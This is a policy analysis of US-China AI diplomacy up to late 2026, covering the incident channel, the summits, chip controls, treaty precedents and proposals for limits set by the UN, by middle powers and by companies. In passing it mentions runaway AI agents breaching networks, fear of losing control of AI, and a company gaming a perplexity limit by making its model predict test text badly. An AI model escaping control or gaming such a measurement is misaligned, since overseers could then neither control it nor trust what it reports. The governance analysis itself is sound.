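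A government that has the facts may still hesitate to use the line. China refused the Pentagon's call after the 2023 balloon incident, when answering would have been a political decision. A fixed reporting threshold would make much of that decision routine, because staff would have to send a report however tense relations were. The two sides could also exchange a message every month, even with nothing to report, to show that the line worked and that someone was reading the messages.

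## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and that the two governments should set up the incident channel. According to American officials, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limits how capable an AI system either country may build. Three questions help in judging how much each step builds confidence: did the country taking it give anything up, can the other country check it, and did the other country respond with a step of its own?

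### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and authorised talks between officials. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about a channel for AI emergencies.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and stalled over export controls. Two Americans who worked on the issue disagree about why China showed little interest in runaway AI. Jake Sullivan thinks Chinese officials found the danger abstract because their country was putting AI into factories and services rather than pursuing AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was so uninterested or unaware. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China is behind because it lacks computing power. Better evidence of the danger could change China's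 position if Sullivan is right, but Remler's account implies that Chinese officials already understood the danger better than they let on.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments announced afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". But the United States had adopted the policy in 2022 and had been urging China to match it, so it made no new concession.

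The Lima statement was also narrow, covering the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the systems that inform it. A country could keep the promise and still let AI sort the satellite warnings that an officer like Petrov has to judge. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check that it is keeping even this narrow promise.

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He told the newspaper that they did not seem particularly interested.

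### The dispute over chips

While diplomats discussed AI safety, the two governments were in a trade dispute over AI hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules in October 2023, a month before the Woodside meeting, and again on 2 December 2024, about two weeks after Lima. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to ammunition.

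By May 2026 the United States and China had both eased some trade restrictions, in what specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, published by a Stanford University project, described as six months of mutual de-escalation. The United States kept its strict controls on the best chips but allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, and loosened restrictions on trade in mid-range chips and equipment. China suspended export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026.

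### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from the public. The model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his officials quietly explored reviving the emergency channel. One official said its form and formality were "yet to be determined".

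The mood in Washington was still hostile. In April the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything.

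When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The two governments have used this broad phrase to describe their joint work since. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had also agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, but he gave no date or agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, officials were planning a September meeting, which would be the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

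### One agreement with two names

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for about eight hours to prepare the next summit, and discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents. Trump was less eager. Before Xi arrived, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune.

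After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China each published a list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
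| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own. The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could cause trouble later because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that no such system was involved.

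More importantly, neither text defines an incident, and the experts who spoke to VOA about the channel had different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected notice when an AI agent got into the other country's computers without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

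In addition to the eight numbered results, the Chinese list includes an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Such a memorandum could help with an accident involving military AI, which a channel between civilian agencies might handle too slowly.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the next summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

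Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Accounts of what they agreed on AI differ a good deal. The table compares these accounts with Xinhua's full Chinese-language report, which serves as China's official readout.

| Claim | Who made it | In China's readout? |
|---|---|---|
| **The two countries should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control** | Xi | Yes, as Xi's own view |
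| **They should cooperate more on "super intelligence"** | Trump | Yes, as Trump's own view |
| **They will draw up an action plan for their relationship** | Both | Yes, as a joint agreement, with no details on AI |
| **Humans must be involved in military decisions** | Bessent, on 20 November | No |
| **There will be "joint guardrails"** | Trump, on 20 November | No |
| **There will be "minimum guardrails"** | A news aggregator | No |

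VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions, so the evidence for it is Bessent's account. He had travelled with Trump and sat beside him at the start of the meeting, so he was well placed to know, and he called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements. But the Chinese government has less reason to feel bound by an agreement it did not publish.

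"Minimum guardrails" has even weaker support. It comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which quotes it without naming a speaker. The next day, Trump did tell reporters about "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. He did not explain what the guardrails were.

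Bessent described the military agreement in three ways during one interview, with different meanings. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a human. If a general ordered a major attack using drones that choose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the third version because a human launched it, but it would violate the first because no human was involved in choosing the targets.

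Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human must do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little time to check it. Both armed forces have reasons to keep these definitions loose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

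China's readout also contains nothing about two promises from September, to hold a session of the AI dialogue in November and to open the incident channel.

### Chips in other people's data centres

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. US controls already banned shipping Nvidia's best chips to China, but a Chinese company could still train a model on them by renting time in a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

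China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could retaliate by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire later that month. Xi nevertheless greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, the first time he had met any foreign leader there since taking power. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought China was relying on Trump personally to stop a "spiral" of export controls and would avoid a move on rare earths that could wreck the trade truce.

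Bessent sees no contradiction between the chip rules and the talks, and told CNBC that the race and the military agreement are "two very different" matters. He also called Chinese AI models dangerous, blamed them for AI-based cyberattacks, and said this was a reason for American companies to stay ahead. Beijing, by contrast, has treated chips and safety as one subject since Geneva. The Treasury and State Departments helped draft the November rules, so Chinese officials were discussing AI safety with the same departments that were cutting off their access to computing power.

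The American position is defensible. If the United States dropped its chip controls to create goodwill, it would give up part of its lead in return for talks, and China could buy the chips without agreeing to anything. But the timing made it harder for Xi to claim at home that cooperation had brought results.

### What did the steps cost?

The table applies the three questions to the main AI agreements and to the two largest concessions in the trade dispute.

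| Step | Did it cost the giver anything? | Can the other side check it? | Did the other side respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lima statement** | Very little | No | Yes, with the same promise |
| **AI dialogue** | Officials' time | Yes, by seeing who turns up | Yes, both agreed to it |
| **Incident channel** | Little until one side has to report a failure | Partly, from the victim's own records | Both agreed to it, but it has yet to prove itself |
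| **Military understanding in Shenzhen** | Little, unless "major" has a broad meaning | No | China has not confirmed it in its readout |
| **American sales of the H200** | Part of the lead in computing power | Yes, the buyers have the chips | China eased its mineral controls in the same period |
| **China's suspension of mineral controls** | Leverage over American industry | Yes, the minerals arrive or they don't | The United States eased some chip controls, then tightened others |

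The trade concessions do best on all three counts, although neither government made them for the sake of AI safety. They are poor evidence of good intentions, because a hostile state might also sell chips or minerals for the money. Either government can also reverse its concession at short notice.

Access to the H200 chip was a smaller concession than it looked, because a concession reassures a rival less if the rival doesn't want it. Bessent acknowledged "a paucity of orders" from China, which is trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

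The incident channel has the most room to improve. A government risks almost nothing by announcing it, but the first honest report of a serious failure would expose that government to blame and might reveal a weakness in one of its companies' models. A prompt report would therefore be much better evidence of good faith than the creation of the channel.

### Rival plans for the rest of the world

In Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it". His remarks about "moderate regulations" do not strictly contradict this, because two countries can agree on rules without accepting a global regulator. But he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". As long as an American president believes that, the race is a prisoner's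 dilemma for him, and reassurance from China can't do much.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It would coordinate rules and help poorer countries get access to AI, but it would not slow AI development.

A year later China signed up 28 countries, mainly from the global South, as AI partners at a conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared this progress. Alarm over Mythos better explains American interest, since American officials were already exploring a channel for talks in May. India has stayed out of WAICO because it distrusts China, according to The Tribune.

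An organisation like this could help countries that have little computing power of their own, but it would do little about the dangers of frontier AI without the United States, where most of the leading developers are. China's official accounts of the 2026 summits contain no offer to slow its own AI development. The Tribune's column accuses Beijing of taking "the high ground on governance rhetoric while conceding nothing on capability". That is fair, although Washington has conceded nothing either. Both countries declined to sign a September declaration on frontier AI by about 20 other governments.

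### The limit of the relationship, or a beginning?

Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on, because a country that expects to catch up in the AI race has little reason to accept rules that would freeze its position. Past negotiations give another reason for caution. According to the Los Angeles Times, China has repeatedly won concessions by claiming to be behind, including in its entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under President Obama, which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage. The Tribune expects talks to manage suspicion "rather than dissolving it", because the two governments also disagree about open models, data and state regulation.

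Others see the small results as a start. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation. Triolo believes the incident channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides find a way to protect sensitive information. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, credited the May summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested starting with something easier than AI. He told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that progress on farm trade could "build more mutual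 trust".

The record since 2023 gives only limited support to the optimists' view that small agreements create momentum. After the Lima statement, the two governments let the subject drop for about eighteen months, and they returned to it because of Mythos, a frightening new model. The emergency channel they had discussed in Woodside, however, was still the obvious thing to ask for, and they agreed on it within five months of the first summit after Mythos appeared. The earlier talks may have sped up this agreement without making either side more trusting.

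### Preparations for Miami

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews (*Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*). American officials had planned since the summer to trim the agenda and use the summit as a backdrop for this meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*).

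Trade is likely to take up most of the two leaders' time. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens when their truce expires on 10 January 2027. On AI, they could put the military understanding in writing, with a definition of "major", and agree which incidents each side must report. Both steps would be useful, and neither would require giving up any chips.

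## Can confidence-building lead to a binding AI institution?

The incident channel and the AI dialogue commit the United States and China to very little. Supporters of the stepwise route hope that a binding agreement, backed by an institution, can follow. In four often-cited cases, a modest first step led to a binding agreement two and a half to fifteen years later.

### From first step to treaty

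The last column of the table shows how many times the length of tasks AI models can complete would double in the same interval, at the recent rate of one doubling every four months.

| First step | Binding agreement | Years between | When did relations improve? | AI doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helsinki Final Act, August 1975** | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, November 1990 | 15 | Before the treaty, under Gorbachev | 46 |
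| **Argentine–Brazilian nuclear cooperation agreement, May 1980** | Agreement on peaceful use only, with joint inspectors, July 1991 | 11 | Before the first step, and again from 1985 | 34 |
| **Irish resolution at the UN, December 1961** | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 6½ | Partly before, from 1963, though the superpowers stayed enemies | 20 |
| **Vienna Convention, March 1985** | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2½ | The main parties were not enemies | 7 or 8 |

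People cite these cases because they ended in a treaty, so the cases can't show how often first steps lead to one. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites since 1992, and the United States and China signed their maritime agreement in 1998, but neither pair has gone on to limit its weapons. The starting dates are also partly a matter of choice. The Montreal Protocol took ten years if counted from the UN's first ozone meeting in 1977.

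In all three cases that involved rivals, some improvement in relations came before the treaty. The two quickest agreements also restricted the rivals' armed forces least, since CFCs had no military value and the superpowers kept all their warheads. The two agreements that covered the rivals' own arsenals and secret plants took eleven and fifteen years. Limits on frontier AI would apply to programmes that Washington and Beijing both see as sources of military power, so the slower cases are the closer comparison, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

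### The pace of AI

The four-month doubling time comes from METR, a research institute that times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the length of task a model can complete in about half its attempts. In *Can Trump and Xi cooperate to guide humanity through the AI revolution?*, Finkel says this length doubled every seven months from 2020 to 2024 and has doubled every four months since. He thinks the models released in September 2026 have probably shortened the doubling time again, but he offers no measurement.

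Suppose a model can complete a task that takes a person one working day. If the current trend continued for thirty months, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, a model could complete a task that takes a person about eight months. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the figure would be about four weeks. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and the larger numbers in the table only extrapolate it. But even at the slower rate, diplomats who began now would be writing rules for systems that nobody has yet built or tested.

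Frightened governments can move faster. In 1963, with the Cuban crisis still recent, three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty eight weeks after Kennedy's speech. Twenty-eight months after scientists reported the ozone hole, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of CFCs. In 2026, the agreement on an incident channel came five months after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

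However, diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the United States and Britain had presented a draft of a partial ban in August 1962. The negotiators also saved time by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspections. An AI scare might likewise lead to a quick agreement on whatever governments can already check, such as the number of chips in a data centre. Checks that involve re-running training would have to wait, because engineers have yet to build the trusted clusters they require.

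### The case for small steps

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that talks don't require trust, only a shared fear of losing control of AI. The Washington think tank believes the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to feel that fear, because a rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. Beijing probably thinks it can manage its own developers and worries more about an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors.

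Shortly before the September summit, the think tank proposed five results for the two governments to aim at:

1. a line for urgent AI safety concerns;
2. a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development;
3. a regular working group, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a declaration that both sides will publish their research on keeping AI under control;
5. a joint statement by the two presidents.

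The summit produced the line and a date for more talks. The definition matters more to anyone who wants a treaty, because it would settle in advance what kind of event obliges the two governments to discuss limits. It also addresses one of China's demands. In a post that many analysts read as Beijing's terms for the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked for a distinction between real security threats and technological competition.

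CCTV also wanted the United States to prove that any rules bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly done so, because it has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but not Chinese open models. That assessment is generous, because the Trump administration keeps its framework for these restrictions secret and Chinese officials can't see what it requires.

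Treasury Secretary Bessent seemed to rule out limits on 8 September, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken at face value, this is an assurance problem, so good evidence of Chinese restraint might change his mind. It probably wouldn't change Trump's if Trump still believes that "whoever wins SI wins".

Either the United States or China could publish research on controlling AI without waiting for the other. American methods might end up in Chinese open models and make them safer for everyone, though RAND researchers have warned that some safety research also helps developers build stronger systems.

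Some supporters of confidence-building doubt that a larger agreement is possible yet. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee (2026) expects a comprehensive agreement to take years and sees emergency arrangements as the minimum common ground until then.

### Talks in place of limits

Small steps can also become a substitute for the limits they were meant to lead to. The UN's work on cyberattacks is a long-running example. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an op-ed by an Indian defence adviser, describes how the UN first convened a group of government experts on the subject in 2004. In 2015 the group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including that states should not attack critical infrastructure and should report security flaws responsibly.

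The next group deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States, and both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021. The UN now has a permanent forum, but after 22 years the norms are still not binding.

American, Russian and Chinese experts all took part in the 2015 agreement. That December, five months after the group's report, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainians. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. The norms included no inspections or penalties. According to the op-ed, they still did some good by building habits of consultation and a common language, but there probably won't be a decade to do the same for AI.

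### Who gains while the talks go on?

A country that is behind may use talks to catch up, as many in Washington believe China has done before. A hotline carries little of this risk, because it does not require either side to slow down. Joint testing carries more, because it might teach the follower something useful, and a pause carries the most, because it would help a follower that cheated. The risk to the United States therefore grows as the two sides move from communication to limits.

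Governments also change. If the United States and China took 30 months to get from their September 2026 agreement to a treaty, they would sign it in March 2029, two months after a new American president takes office. The treaty would then need 67 votes in the Senate. A president can avoid a Senate vote with an executive agreement, but a successor can drop it, as Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018.

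A government's priorities can shift even when the same people stay in power. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht points to the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about product safety. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government reopened compromises their officials had reached, and the law nearly failed. Leicht expects the same to happen to any AI treaty, because governments will keep changing their minds about what AI is for and what they fear from it.

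The most serious objection is that the mistrust may be justified. If two governments want incompatible things, learning more about each other may only confirm their fears. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, sees "no prospect" of something like arms control for powerful AI models, because China would regard it as containment. He compares AI with the South China Sea, where China also sees American naval patrols as an attempt to hold it back.

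Browne's comparison also raises doubts about binding agreements. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague ruled against China's maritime claims, under a UN convention that China had ratified. China called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper" and put more pressure on the Philippines, which had brought the case. The United States has never ratified the convention.

### Waiting for a crisis

Leicht concludes that governments will agree on AI only after something has gone wrong. He wrote before the 2026 talks, and his claim that Washington wanted nothing from other countries on AI now looks too strong, but his historical argument doesn't depend on that claim. The naval powers limited their battleships in 1922 because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 Iran deal addressed one danger from one country, and Russia and China supported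 the deal.

He expects rushed summits where leaders themselves settle narrow questions, and he wants experts to prepare short proposals that leaders can adopt one at a time. He also warns that hurried agreements can be bad, like the 1919 Treaty of Versailles.

Governments do not always react quickly to a danger, though. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz came to light in 2002, thirteen years before the nuclear deal. Finkel objects that waiting for a disaster relies on luck, because the disaster would have to be bad enough to shock governments without being catastrophic.

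The 2001 aircraft collision and the 2023 balloon incident did not bring Washington and Beijing together either. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power grid, the two governments would first have to agree that it was an accident. For a crisis to lead to a binding institution, then, the two sides need a little confidence in each other beforehand, or at least a channel that both answer, though neither has to think well of the other.

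### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which he had launched with the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Its first 22 signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

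They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, but they do not ask anyone to slow AI development.

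Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement is non-binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at its launch. The Tribune noted that India, Japan and South Korea also stayed out. The number of countries behind the statement has since passed 30, according to the UN Foundation's [Re]Group Playbook.

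The initiators have tried to make joining easy. Finnish President Alexander Stubb would like a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN, but he told Politico that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it involves the UN. Støre hopes the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency will take it up, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

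These countries did not need American or Chinese confidence to sign, and they could start sharing incident reports among themselves. But they could verify little about frontier AI without the United States and China, where companies build most of it.

### Closing the market to untested models

The middle powers have a combined market that AI companies want to enter. In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU members should admit only companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want the group to have a common plan ready for a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

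Whether a company complies depends on what the group asks it to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes $60 billion a year in profit, $15 billion of it in the group's countries. It would accept tests and audits costing $1 billion to protect that $15 billion. But if the group told it to stop training stronger models, and it expected those models to earn $40 billion, it would leave the group's market instead. Such a group could therefore make testing normal but would struggle to limit capabilities.

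Washington could also retaliate. Leicht points out that middle powers depend on American chips and models, and that the United States has already resisted the EU's AI rules with some success. In July the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* attributes the delay to competitive pressure. The Tribune is more hopeful because the United States and China compete for customers in the middle powers and may not want to lose them to each other.

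The club could start without any understanding between Washington and Beijing, but it would have little control over military laboratories or over Chinese open models that people have already downloaded.

### The United Nations

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes every country. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, calls this the one quality that no club of powerful states or companies can claim. But the General Assembly gave the Dialogue a weak mandate. According to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), it meets for two days a year, may not negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. At that rate, it would meet for at most six days in 30 months, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

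Camelli and de Mooij want governments to use these sessions to prepare a single framework document with six annexes, including one on a common way to evaluate frontier models. Singapore proposed a framework convention at the UN in September 2026, and Türkiye proposed a UN convention. In 2024, Villalobos and Maas had complained in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that very few AI proposals dealt with treaty design.

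Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some poorer countries suspected that safety rules were a way to keep AI from them. She now sees more agreement that safety needs attention. But the UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and its efforts to turn those discussions into a treaty recently suffered a setback.

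The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that mistrust between the United States and China strengthens the case for internationally verified standards. Mistrust is a reason to want verification, but it also makes governments less willing to let foreign inspectors in. At the Security Council in September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI. The Dialogue can keep meeting even if the two powers don't trust each other, but a binding UN institution for frontier AI would need both to take part.

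### Law without a new treaty

The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024, but by September 2026 too few countries had ratified it for it to take effect. The treaty was also not written to slow a race between great powers.

Lawyers can also work out what existing law requires. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings from AI companies make urgent international legal efforts necessary. When official talks on cyber norms stalled, Harold Koh, formerly the State Department's chief lawyer, and other experts formed the Oxford Process and published their own statements of how international law applies to cyberattacks. More than 130 lawyers signed the first two, on health care and vaccine research, according to Just Security. The group plans to take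 up AI next, as Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports.

Some old rules of international law fit AI incidents quite well. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. By analogy, if American officials knew that a runaway AI agent was inside a Chinese hospital's network, China could argue that they had a duty to warn it. Lawyers can make that argument even if the two governments have no confidence in each other, but it would not give anyone the power to inspect a data centre.

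### Limits agreed by companies

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers commit to common limits and not cross one until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, but he warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

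He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Lower scores are better. If a model assigned probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is the *n*th root of 1/(*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ). For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, this is the square root of 16, or 4, which means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

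Unlike a cap on computing power, a limit on perplexity would not go out of date as training methods improve, because it applies to the result of training. But more training on specific tasks, or longer reasoning, can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could also stay within the limit by making its model predict the test text badly. Pachocki also wants to use other measurements, which would help if outsiders carried them out.

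Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman backed the idea and linked it to the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. That accord commits them to very little. A former government negotiator observes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt controls. The only action they say they will take is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

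A firm agreement between competitors to hold back products could break American antitrust law. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can permit coordination on safety. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has exempted some state-authorised conduct from antitrust law, though it now also requires the state to actively supervise the private companies involved. A willing governor and legislature could therefore help even if Congress did nothing.

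The companies would still need to trust one another. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". He wants the companies to take any agreement to governments, including China's. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter on slowing frontier AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they called for ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

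Chinese companies might be easier to bring in than their government. Singer (2025) found in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that DeepSeek and sixteen others signed safety commitments in December 2024 much like those Western companies had made in Seoul that year. The Chinese companies promised to look for severe threats and be open about what their models can do, but they did not promise to stop at any particular level of capability.

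American companies could adopt a common limit without China and keep to it for about as long as their lead lasts. If Trump is right that the lead is at least a year, they would have that long after reaching the limit to persuade Chinese developers to join. If the lead is only a few months, they would need to start those talks well before reaching the limit, and DeepSeek could hardly agree to stop without Beijing's consent.
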